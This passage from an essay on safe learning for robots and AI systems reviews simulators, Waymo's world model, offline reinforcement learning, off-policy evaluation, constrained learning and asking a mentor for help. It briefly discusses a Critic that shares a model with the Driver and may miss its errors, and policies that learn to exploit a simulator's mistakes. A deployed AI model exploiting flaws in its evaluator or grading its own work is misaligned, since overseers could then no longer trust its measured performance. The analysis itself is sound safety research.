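Supervision is part of the cost. If a robot works alone half the time, one remote worker can look after at most two robots. If Ultra's 96.4 per cent is a share of working time, one worker could look after up to 27, though fewer in practice because several robots would sometimes need help at once. A robot has to be fairly good before its work covers the cost of supervising it. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to do their trial and error in simulators instead, which would avoid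 this expense.

Two domains share structure to the extent that the same changes to a policy improve its performance in both. Lifting a plate and lifting a person both require a robot to judge distances, make contact gently and notice when something slips. But a person may also lean forward, get tired or grab the robot's arm in fright. Washing dishes may therefore teach a robot a good deal about reaching and gripping, but nothing about how to tell when a person has their balance.

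Levine is optimistic because he has seen skills combine in unplanned ways. One of his company's laundry robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts, started folding one, found the other in the way and threw it back in the bin, which as far as he knew nobody had set out to teach it. His company makes a similar bet when it lists robotic surgery with construction and warehouse work as fields that shouldn't each have to solve the same basic problems from scratch. But the gains for π\*0.6 were all on jobs that the robot had practised, so they don't establish whether such gains carry over to riskier work.

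Mistakes are informative if somebody can see them, trace the cause and expect the same cause to matter later. Patel asked Levine why chatbots, which are already widely used, haven't started a flywheel of their own. Levine thought they were close to it but said physical work has an advantage, because a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, while a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out.

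A domain can also be too forgiving. A robot that handled only pillows would never find out that it was gripping too hard. In the box-assembly tests, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so it would mainly have learned from them to work faster. Speed is valuable in a factory, but it is bad care to hurry an old man out of his chair.

### Whether cheap mistakes teach carelessness

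A robot that spends years where mistakes do little harm may learn to act as if they never do much. The reward used for π\*0.6 shows how this could happen. Suppose a quick way of setting down a load saves 50 steps but fails one more time in 100 than the careful way. The quick way has the higher expected reward whenever the penalty for failure, C, is below 5,000 steps. A penalty of 1,000 might be sensible for plates, and training would rightly favour speed, but the same habit would be dangerous with a person, for whom the penalty should be far higher.

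Levine's point about recoverable mistakes adds to the worry. A robot that drops a spoon can pick it up and finish the job successfully with only a few seconds lost, but a robot that drops a patient has failed even if it picks her up again.

The best reply is that the carelessness comes from the penalty, not the experience, so designers can change the penalty and keep the experience. Amin and colleagues did this on a small scale. In the espresso task, dropping the portafilter counted as a failure. In the collar test, they began with a policy that often folded the shirt with the collar facing down. They adopted a strict rule against this and reached 97 per cent success after 1,200 attempts, without new demonstrations.

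The later model, π0.7, separates knowledge from habit even more clearly. Ai and colleagues trained it on failed attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. In use, the robot's instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. Without these labels, the model did clearly worse. A system can therefore learn what bad handling looks like without adopting it, if someone has labelled it as bad.

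This answers the charge of carelessness fairly well, but it leaves a gap in what the robot knows. The people who labeled its errors marked coarse ones, such as a missed grasp or the wrong step. They had no reason to mark a grip that was twice as hard as necessary but left a mug undamaged. The same grip could bruise an old woman's arm, and a designer who raises the penalty for bruising still needs another source of information about which grips cause it.

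## The view that simulators and recorded data can replace most real trials

Supporters of this view expect simulators and recorded data to supply most of the experience a system needs for dangerous work, with real trials as a final check. For example, a designer who wants to know which grips bruise an arm could test grips in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, or study records of care that people have already given.

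### Why substitutes are attractive

Simulated driving is limited by computers, not by how much risk the public will accept. The developer who could only double its road tests each year needed 20 years to reach a billion miles. Waymo's *where next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) reports that the company was simulating 10 million miles a day, which adds up to a billion miles in 100 days. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts its simulated total in the tens of billions. According to Mint's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, Baidu claims that its simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, about what one test car with a safety driver covers in three years.

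Simulators can also produce dangerous scenes on demand. *ZYT-World* (2026) points out that road tests are expensive and seldom include the rare events that matter most for safety. If a child runs out from between parked cars once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive a million miles, on average, to record one example. In a simulator, an engineer can start every run two seconds before the child appears, let the car hit the child, change the policy and run the same scene again. A good simulator would therefore restore all three things that caution takes away: a large number of trials, trials close to failure and quick revision after a mistake.

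Robot developers also hope that simulation can replace many real trials. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated ones because failures on real hardware are slow to identify and costly to recover from.

A sick patient is much harder to simulate than a road, but hospitals have plenty of records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) argue in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that ignoring such records would be like telling a clinician to learn only from her own cases. They worked with data on 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, whose doctors could change the treatment every four hours. The average stay lasted 13 of these intervals, which makes about a quarter of a million decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a Korean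 registry of 129,033 stroke patients.

Sergey Levine, who wants robots to practise on dishes and laundry, has also argued for learning from recorded data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) rule out letting a partly trained policy treat patients. Learning from records of past treatment might therefore be the only way to use reinforcement learning in medicine.

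### Three kinds of simulator

In the oldest kind of simulator, engineers write the physics by hand. The program stores the position, speed, mass and friction of every object. Many times a second, it adds up the forces on the objects, calculates where each will be a moment later and draws what the robot's cameras would see. The policy uses those images to choose an action, and the cycle repeats. Thousands of copies can run at once, but they simulate only the effects that engineers wrote in.

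Engineers who work on driving can replay a scene that a car recorded instead of inventing one, but nothing in a recording reacts. Suppose a car once cut across three lanes in front of a Waymo vehicle, which kept its speed, and an engineer replays the scene with a new policy that brakes. The car behind the Waymo didn't slow down in the recording, so it now drives straight through the simulated Waymo. Engineers call this open-loop simulation. In closed-loop simulation, other road users respond to what the car does. Reinforcement learning needs closed-loop simulation because the policy learns from the results of its own actions.

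Camera images have a similar problem. Software can reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from recorded images and draw it from a slightly different position. But if the new policy turns into a side street that the original car drove past, the recording has no images of what is round the corner, so the rendered image breaks up.

A learned world model fills gaps in recorded data. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will register next. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) expresses this prediction as a probability, p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ, c), where oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, o₁…oₜ are the observations so far, a₁…aₜ are the car's actions so far, and c is any conditions the engineer sets, such as the position of another car.

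In *HelloWorld* (2026), the world model generates images from all the car's cameras, and a separate driving policy uses them to plan the next stretch of the route. The world model then generates what the cameras would see along that route, so the images follow the new path when the policy departs from the original drive. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the carmaker Xiaomi tests its own driving software in a loop like this. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a reconstruction-based simulator with a generative one, using the same driving policy and loop for both, which isolates the effect of where the images come from.

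Once the car leaves the recorded path, the policy and the world model both work from unfamiliar inputs. The policy reacts to generated images, and the world model builds on its own earlier output, so a lane marking that is slightly wrong in one second may be badly wrong ten seconds later. HelloWorld therefore adapts its world model to continue from images the model generated itself. Tests that compare single predictions with a recording can't detect how these errors grow.

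### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road data, so they have little data on events its cars have never encountered. Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the output of its cars' sensors, both camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The resulting model can simulate driving through a tornado or encountering an elephant.

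Engineers can control the scenes in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can move other road users, alter the road or change the traffic lights. They can type a description to change the weather or time of day, or to generate an entirely new scene. Waymo can also start from an ordinary dashcam video and generate what its own sensors would have recorded there. It considers this the most realistic method because real footage determines most of the scene. Long scenes are harder to simulate because quality tends to decline as the simulation runs, so Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for them.

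Waymo's cars have presumably never scanned an elephant with lidar, so the model has to infer the laser reflections from videos of elephants and lidar recordings of other things. The resulting simulation is probably good enough to teach a car to stop for a very large animal, but it is much weaker evidence of what an elephant would do next. Waymo's announcement includes videos of the simulated scenes but gives no figures for how closely they match reality.

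### From a flagged event to a tested release

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the company uses simulation to improve its cars' driving. Waymo derives three systems from one large model: a Driver, a Simulator, and a Critic that scores the driving. It trains a big version of each and then a smaller one that imitates it, because the big versions are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

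Some of the training is reinforcement learning done entirely in simulation. A longer training cycle starts with real driving. If a driverless car brakes late behind a delivery van, for example, the Critic flags the event in the car's logs. Waymo then generates better responses, such as braking earlier, and uses them as training data. The retrained Driver is tested in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone, and Waymo releases the new version only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo can therefore use one late stop in real traffic to create any number of simulated practice stops, without endangering anyone.

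Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains, because the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model. If that model mistakes a certain kind of trailer for open road, the Driver may misjudge the trailer, the Simulator may draw it wrongly and the Critic may miss the error. Waymo may also catch such a fault through rider complaints, human expert review and a separate system in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

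Waymo has far more simulated miles than real ones, but it doesn't hold the third view in its strongest form. It writes that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when they drive alone. The longer cycle needs those situations because it begins with an event that the simulator's designers didn't have to think of.

### Randomising the simulator

Even a good simulator gets some of the physics and images wrong. This simulation gap is dangerous because training favours whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on its errors.

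Suppose a dishwashing robot holds a plate weighing six newtons (about 600 grams) between two fingers. If each finger presses with force F and the friction coefficient is μ, friction can support a weight of 2μF. The simulator sets μ at 0.5, so six newtons from each finger is just enough, and the robot learns to press only a little harder than that. A wet plate in a real kitchen has a μ of 0.3 and needs ten newtons from each finger, so the robot drops it.

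The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's settings from run to run. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes this as drawing the settings from a range so broad that reality is unlikely to fall outside it. If ξ stands for the settings, p(ξ) for the distribution they come from and J(π, ξ) for the return that policy π earns under them, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average J(π, ξ) over p(ξ). If the friction coefficient μ can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, a robot that must never drop a plate can either always press with 15 newtons or learn to tighten its grip when the plate begins to slip. The second is better, but it requires sensors that detect slipping.

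*Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) credits Sadeghi and Levine with using domain randomisation for real-world navigation in 2017. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes randomising visual features, such as lighting and texture, from randomising physical properties, such as mass and friction. A robot trained with varied lighting but constant friction may still drop a wet plate.

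Early versions used fixed ranges. *Physical AI* (2026) describes automatic domain randomisation, in which the settings start at values measured in the real world. The program tests the policy at the edges of each range, then widens the range if the policy performs well there and narrows it if not. Developers can also alter simulated images to look more like real ones, or mix real demonstrations into the training data, as Ban and colleagues did with five demonstrations. *Physical AI* recommends that developers report how much real-world data they used for this adaptation, which is sensible because a policy described as "trained in simulation" may have needed a lot of real data.

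Randomisation tends to make a policy prepare for bad cases, and in care work that can do harm. A grip of fifteen newtons won't hurt a plate, but a robot that always holds an arm as firmly as the most slippery sleeve requires will hold most arms too hard. Randomisation also covers only the settings that engineers chose to vary. If the simulator has no setting for how easily skin bruises, the robot won't learn about bruising, however widely the engineers vary the friction.

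### Imitating the records

The simplest way to use records is imitation learning. Levine and colleagues explain why it gets less reliable as the job gets longer.

Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses wrongly in a situation like those in the records, and H the number of decisions in the job. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the expected number of mistakes would be Hε. But a mistake can lead to situations unlike those in the records, where the policy can make further mistakes. There are H chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to H decisions, so the best general guarantee is C + H²ε mistakes, where C is a constant. With 100 decisions and an error rate of one in 1,000, Hε is 0.1 and H²ε is 10.

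The guarantee improves to C + Hε if an expert can supply the right action for the situations the policy itself gets into. This helps explain why corrections helped household robots more than extra demonstrations did. However, the policy has to act before anyone can correct it, which in a high-stakes domain requires a simulator or a real trial.

### Offline reinforcement learning

Imitation reproduces doctors' bad decisions along with their good ones. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the results of those decisions, so it may find a policy better than the average doctor's. It learns from a fixed set of records, each with a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and the policy doesn't act until training is over. It can also combine parts of different records. Levine and colleagues suggest that a robot with data on making one soup with onions and meat and another with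 carrots and cucumbers could probably learn to make one with onions and carrots.

Many of these methods learn a function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions afterwards. Training repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over every action a′ available in the next situation, s′.

The trouble comes from taking the maximum over estimated values. Suppose every treatment for a condition has the same 70 per cent survival rate, and ten of the treatments appear in the records only twice each. The chance that both patients survived is 49 per cent for each of these treatments, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 99.9 per cent. A learner that trusts those averages will almost certainly prefer a treatment that was merely lucky. An action with no records is even more dangerous, because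 the network has to extrapolate its value from other cases. That estimate may be far too high, and taking the maximum selects overestimates.

A learner that could act would try the overrated treatment, get a poor result and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't do this, so it keeps its overestimates, which is the hot stove effect in reverse. The overestimates also spread backward, because the learner uses the inflated value of s′ to estimate the value of the situation before it, then uses that estimate for the one before that. Levine and colleagues describe tests on a simulated running robot in which the policy improved at first, then got much worse as training continued. Larger sets of records didn't generally prevent this.

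Gottesman and colleagues used sepsis data to learn treatment policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, above aggressive treatment.

The two main remedies are to keep the new policy close to the one that produced the records and to lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning takes the second approach, and *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022) applied it to sepsis. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), older ways of stabilizing training reduce the overestimates only slightly. The newer remedies work better, but they make the learner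 reluctant to try actions without a record of success. If a better treatment is rare in the records, a conservative learner will probably not choose it.

Learning from recorded data can work well when records are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. Levine and colleagues cite a system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on real robots still improved it considerably. They also observe that robotics would have much less need of elaborate simulators if learning from records worked reliably, which is a problem for anyone who relies on both substitutes.

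### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

Before a hospital lets a new policy treat anyone, it will want to know whether the policy would do better than its doctors. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the doctors' records. The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman and colleagues give the estimate as

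V = (1/N) × the sum of wₙRₙ over all N patients,

where Rₙ is the return for patient n, for example 1 if she survived and 0 if she died. Her weight is

wₙ = the product over all steps t of π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ),

where π is the new policy and β is the doctors'. If doctors give a drug to one patient in five and the new policy would give it to everyone, each patient who got the drug has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and stands in for five patients. The others have a weight of zero.

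The method is correct on average, but the product becomes a problem when treatment has many steps. Suppose the new policy picks a single action at each of 10 steps, and doctors chose that action half the time. A record then matches at every step with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A hospital with 20,000 patients gets about 20 usable histories, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest contribute nothing.

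If 16 of the 20 survived, the estimated survival rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. To cut the margin to two points, the hospital would need about 1,500 matching histories, and so about 1.6 million patients. Everything depends on how often the doctors already do what the new policy recommends:

| Agreement at each step | Records that match at all 10 steps | Usable histories from 20,000 patients |
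|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | About 7,000 |
| 70 per cent | 2.8 per cent | About 565 |
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent | About 20 |
| 30 per cent | 0.0006 per cent | Probably none |

Recorded data is useful for predicting the results of small changes to existing practice, but it is unreliable for large changes, which might teach us the most.

Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes it as the number of full-information examples that the data are equivalent to. In the hospital example it is 20. Uneven weights also reduce it. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four, because that one patient has about half the total weight.

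Real figures can be as bad as the invented ones. Gottesman and colleagues set aside 3,855 patients for testing, and on average only 25 of them had a weight above zero. The figure can be bad even when treatments are short. Rhee's stroke patients had only two decision points each, but some treatments were so much rarer than others that the effective sample size was 0.21 per cent of the 44,894 patients, or about 94.

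Other estimators make better use of the data but have drawbacks. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Direct methods use all the records to fit a model of the new policy's value, but they depend on the model's predictions about unfamiliar actions. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights to reduce the variance, but still perform poorly when the effective sample size is small. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers of a well-known system for recommending sepsis treatment defended their use of importance sampling and conceded that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

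### What the simulator or the records must contain

Importance sampling works only if doctors sometimes took each action that the new policy would take. As Gottesman and colleagues put it, "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". If doctors never took one of those actions, its weight has a zero in the denominator, however many records there are.

The records must also include everything that influenced both the treatment and the result. A nurse may notice that a patient looks grey and get him a stronger drug. If nobody writes down how he looked, the drug will seem to cause deaths because the sickest patients got it. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every such influence, so somebody who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

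Simulators depend on the same kind of assumption. Engineers who write the physics by hand have to know which effects matter. A world model learns the effects from recordings, so its predictions are least reliable for actions that don't appear in the recordings. A policy trained inside it may also learn to exploit the model's errors, much as an offline learner picks the treatments it has overrated.

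A robot can't learn from a care home's records which grips bruise an old woman's arm. The log may mention a bruise, but carers don't write down how firmly they held her. They could fill part of this gap by wearing gloves that record pressure during their ordinary work. Collecting this data would take months of real care, but no trials by a robot.

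## The view that systems can learn on the job within safety limits

Sensor gloves can record how firmly carers hold people, but not what happens when a robot holds them. Supporters of this view therefore want robots to keep learning on the job, within a safety limit. Staying within that limit is hard before the robot has learned much about what causes harm.

### Writing down the limit

Researchers usually express the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use a standard version. The system works in episodes of H steps each. At every step it earns a reward between 0 and 1 and incurs a cost between 0 and 1, where cost stands for harm or danger. The system looks for the policy π that

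maximises V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b,

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode, V_c(π) is the expected total cost, and b is the safety limit.

Suppose an episode is one lift of 20 steps, and each step on which the woman is off balance counts as 1 toward the limit b, which the care home sets at 3. A fast policy that earns a reward of 18 but leaves her off balance for five steps on average breaks the limit, while a slower one that earns 15 and averages two such steps is allowed.

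Physical Intelligence had to choose a penalty for failure. When reward and cost are kept separate, the designer sets a limit on cost instead, and the algorithm works out the penalty. It scores each policy by its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost, and picks the policy with the highest score. It then raises λ if that policy's estimated cost is above the limit, or lowers λ if it is below. The algorithm repeats these steps until λ is about right.

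The limit applies to an average, so a policy that meets it exactly still leaves the woman unsteady for three steps in a typical lift, and for more in a bad one. Researchers use "zero violation" to mean that expected cost stays within b, which can still allow injuries.

### The price of a strict limit

Liu and colleagues calculated how many episodes a system needs to learn a good policy under such a limit. If the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, the number is about

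SAH³/ε²,

where S is the number of situations the system can be in, A is the number of actions it can choose from, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the permitted error. The final policy's reward comes within ε of the best possible, and its cost is at most b + ε. Learning with no safety limit at all takes about as many episodes, so in this sense the limit is free.

If the final policy must stay within b, the number rises to about

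SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

ζ is the limit on unsteady steps minus the number expected under the safest possible policy. If the most careful way of lifting leaves the woman unsteady for one step on average and the limit is three, ζ is 2. The second number is H²/ζ² times the first. With H = 20 and ζ = 2, that is 400/4, or 100 times as many lifts.

This is because the system's estimates of how many unsteady steps it will take contain errors, so it has to aim slightly below b to be sure of staying within it. Aiming lower by Δ can reduce the reward by as much as ΔH/ζ, because a small ζ leaves few policies to choose from. The algorithm sets Δ at ζε/(2H) to keep that loss to ε/2. If ε is 1, Δ is 0.05 of an unsteady step, whereas the relaxed version can work with a margin of 0.5. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so ten times the precision takes 100 times the trials.

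With 100 situations and five actions, the formulas give four million lifts for the relaxed version and 400 million for the strict one. These figures are useful for comparing the two versions but not as forecasts, because the formulas leave out constants and logarithms and describe the worst case, in which the robot learns nothing about one situation from another. A robot that can generalise from one lift to a similar one should need far fewer. The strict version also requires the designer to supply ζ, which means knowing beforehand how safe the safest policy is.

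The comparison shows that a strict limit adds the most lifts when even the best available care is barely safe enough, as it may be with a very frail person. By contrast, if the safest policy had no unsteady steps and the limit were ten, ζ would be 10 and the strict version would need only four times as many lifts.

### Harm during learning

A policy that ends up safe can still have hurt people while it was learning. During learning, Liu and colleagues limit only a running total. They subtract the limit b from each episode's expected cost, add up the differences over all episodes, and count a total above zero as a violation. Safe episodes can therefore offset dangerous ones. If the limit is three expected unsteady steps per lift, a lift with six is three over, but three lifts with two each cancel it out. The recorded violation is then zero, even though the woman who had the bad lift was still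 put at risk.

Yonathan Efroni and colleagues had earlier used a stricter measure, which adds up only the episodes that exceed the limit. This is much closer to what a care home would want to know.

The final policy in Liu and colleagues' algorithm has a related weakness. It is a mixture of every policy the system used while learning, so each new lift in effect uses one of them at random. The mixture stays within the safety limit on average, but some of the early policies in it may not. A hospital would find it hard to justify lifting a patient with a robot that might behave as it did in its first week.

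Experiments with simulated cars show how much harm a system can do while learning. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tested a method called COX-Q. When its estimates of danger are high, COX-Q is designed to explore only in directions that should both raise the reward and reduce the danger. It also takes smaller exploratory steps when a full step would break the safety limit. The researchers trained it for 512,000 steps in each of three traffic scenarios, counted the collisions and departures from the road, and then tested the finished policy on 2,000 drives. They trained CAL, an older method, in the same way.

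| Scenario | CAL: unsafe events while learning | CAL: collisions in 2,000 test drives | COX-Q: unsafe events while learning | COX-Q: collisions in 2,000 test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 186 | 1,665 | 99 |
| Intersection without lights | 739 | 23 | 1,123 | 12 |
| T-junction without lights | 1,675 | 36 | 1,794 | 21 |

The counts leave out the first 5,120 steps, when the cars presumably drove worst. COX-Q did much better than another method, which had 5,513 unsafe events at the T-junction, but its record would still have been catastrophic on a real road.

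COX-Q ended up with fewer collisions than CAL but had more unsafe events while learning. At the intersection, it had 384 more unsafe events in training and then about ten fewer collisions in every 2,000 test drives. At that rate, the better policy would need roughly 77,000 drives to make up for the extra harm. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks, so another run might change the exact figures.

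The cars also had a nominally strict limit. Each crash carried a penalty of 10, and the limit was an average penalty of 0.01 per drive, or roughly one crash in 1,000 drives. The team set the limit this low so that the system would exceed it throughout training, and training would always push the system to reduce its penalties. This was a sensible way to test the method in a simulator, but the limit was only a target and didn't protect anyone.

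In another set of tests, simulated robots had to reach a goal without hitting scattered hazards. Early in training, the robots rarely met a hazard, underestimated the danger and broke the safety limit. Li and colleagues concluded that when harm is rare, underestimating it is a bigger problem than how the system explores. This is a problem for elder care and driving, where serious harm is rare and the system would need good estimates of it from the first day.

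### Expanding outward from known safety

A more protective approach starts with an action known to be safe and moves away from it gradually. Suppose a robot lifts a volunteer at five centimetres a second, and she sways by four centimetres. The care home allows ten centimetres of sway, and engineers are confident that each extra centimetre per second adds at most two centimetres of sway. The robot can try any speed up to eight centimetres a second, because the sway would be at most 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 centimetres.

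If she sways by only five centimetres at that speed, the robot can go up to 10.5 centimetres a second. If she then sways by eight centimetres, the robot can next go up to only 11.5. The safe set grows with each trial, but by less as the robot gets closer to the limit. The method is safe only if the engineers are right about the two centimetres. If her knees suddenly give way at nine centimetres a second, the calculation is wrong and the robot drops her.

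Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, developed a version for systems subject to random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. Their method needs at least one set of controls known to be safe, and it assumes that similar controls have similar results. It estimates the probability that each new set will keep the system safe, subtracts a margin for uncertainty and rejects the set if the result is below the required level. It then tries the remaining set whose results are most uncertain. Each trial must also be likely to end in a state from which the system can restart.

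The team tested this on a simulated object moving around a square, with strong disturbances in one part of it. After 1,000 rounds, they compared the system's predictions of safety with the true probabilities for 1,000 randomly chosen controls:

| Permitted probability of being unsafe | Mean squared error in predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.0023 |

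The system with the strictest limit had about 300 times the error of the one with no limit. Both had the same number of trials, so the whole difference comes from how varied the trials were. Many of the errors are for controls the cautious system would never use, so they matter less than they seem to. But they also mean that the system may reject a safe control.

A system that learns within safety limits may never discover some safe settings. If a band of dangerous settings separates two safe regions, a system that starts in one can't cross to learn about the other. Similarly, a car that must avoid ice can't explore the good road beyond an icy stretch. More trials on the near side won't help, so the car needs another source of information, such as a map or a recording by someone who has driven there.

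### Falling back on a trusted policy

A system can explore more freely if it has a safe policy to fall back on. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a trusted policy that is safe but not very good, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. The system tries its own policy and switches to the trusted one before its allowance of harm runs out.

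At every step, the system adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then hands over to the trusted policy. Suppose the allowance for an episode is 10 and the system has used 4. If the forecast is 5, the total is 9 and the system goes ahead. If the forecast is 7, the total is 11 and it switches. (The real calculation also gives less weight to later costs.)

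The forecast is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for uncertainty. The system trains several neural networks to predict what will happen next and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. The predictions differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the forecast rises and the system switches sooner. Collecting data lowers the forecast, so the system can use its own policy for longer.

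The system does its riskier practice inside this learned model. A practice run ends wherever the real system would have had to switch to the trusted policy, and the system then receives only the reward expected from that policy. This creates an incentive to find better routes that don't force a switch.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the limit in every episode. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the total over all episodes. But they assume that the trusted policy is safe, that the model's uncertainty estimates are realistic, and that the system can reset after each episode.

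They tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The trusted policy came from a simulator and took a cautious route. In five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the trusted policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. The paper plots average cost without counting individual collisions, so the car may have touched a tyre. The result is still some of the better evidence for the fourth view, because the car improved on real hardware without the thousands of crashes in Li and colleagues' simulator.

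The hardest requirement to meet in elder care is a trusted policy that is safe to switch to from any position the robot has reached. A car can often slow down and pull over. But if a robot has an old woman halfway out of bed, stopping may leave her hanging from its arms, and lowering her may twist her hip. A simulator that models her body incorrectly may also be wrong about which fallback is safe.

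Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, try to do without a fallback. Their method uses a number, h, which measures how far the system is from danger. For a car, h might be the distance to the vehicle in front, minus the minimum safe gap. The closer the car gets to danger, the more slowly it may approach. It might be allowed to close the gap at ten metres a second when h is 20 metres, but at only one metre a second when h is two metres.

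If the car's model of its brakes is too uncertain to show that any action satisfies this rule, the car takes the action that could, on an optimistic estimate, increase h the fastest. It measures the effect, updates its model and repeats until it can again identify a safe action. Capone and colleagues prove that the car will very probably identify one before it reaches the danger, if it takes measurements often enough and a sufficiently safe action always exists. They tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter.

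Learning on the job suits a machine whose sensors show within a fraction of a second whether an action is working. It wouldn't suit a robot that lifts people when a bad lift causes a sore shoulder only a week later, because the robot has no early reading it could use to correct itself.

### Asking a person when unsure

The system can also ask a mentor what to do in the current situation, as an AI doctor might ask a supervising doctor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and measure success by the probability of getting through the whole job without one.

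This standard is demanding. If a robot has a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 10,000 steps is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink towards zero, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step does so.

The first result is that, in the worst case, a system that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. This can happen when situations fall into a great many groups and the right action in one group reveals nothing about the right action in another. A system that rarely asks has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

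The second result is more hopeful, but it depends on two conditions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a rule simple enough to learn from examples, and an action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The system keeps several candidate rules and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random now and then, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar enough situation. Both the extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks then fall towards zero.

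The share of steps on which the system asks for help may fall very slowly. Over T steps, the guaranteed limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If one number is enough, the limit for a million steps is about 100,000 questions, or one step in ten. With ten numbers, the limit is 72 per cent of steps, and it doesn't fall to one in ten until the system has taken 10⁴² steps. Like Liu and colleagues' formulas, this one leaves out other factors and describes the worst case. But a robot that sees an old man through a camera needs far more than ten numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will stop needing help within a human lifetime.

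A system could also avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to systems that must also earn a high reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the system has no way to tell which is which. The system can't learn by trying, because the first mistake is permanent, but it can solve the problem by asking the mentor a single question.

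Many earlier guarantees avoid this difficulty by assuming that the system can always recover or start again, or by comparing it only with what was still possible after its mistake. By that last standard, a robot that drops a patient can still score perfectly afterward if it does the best it can from then on. The 2025 paper instead compares the system with a mentor who began in the same place and didn't make the mistake. It proves that, under similar conditions, the system can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent and it can never start again.

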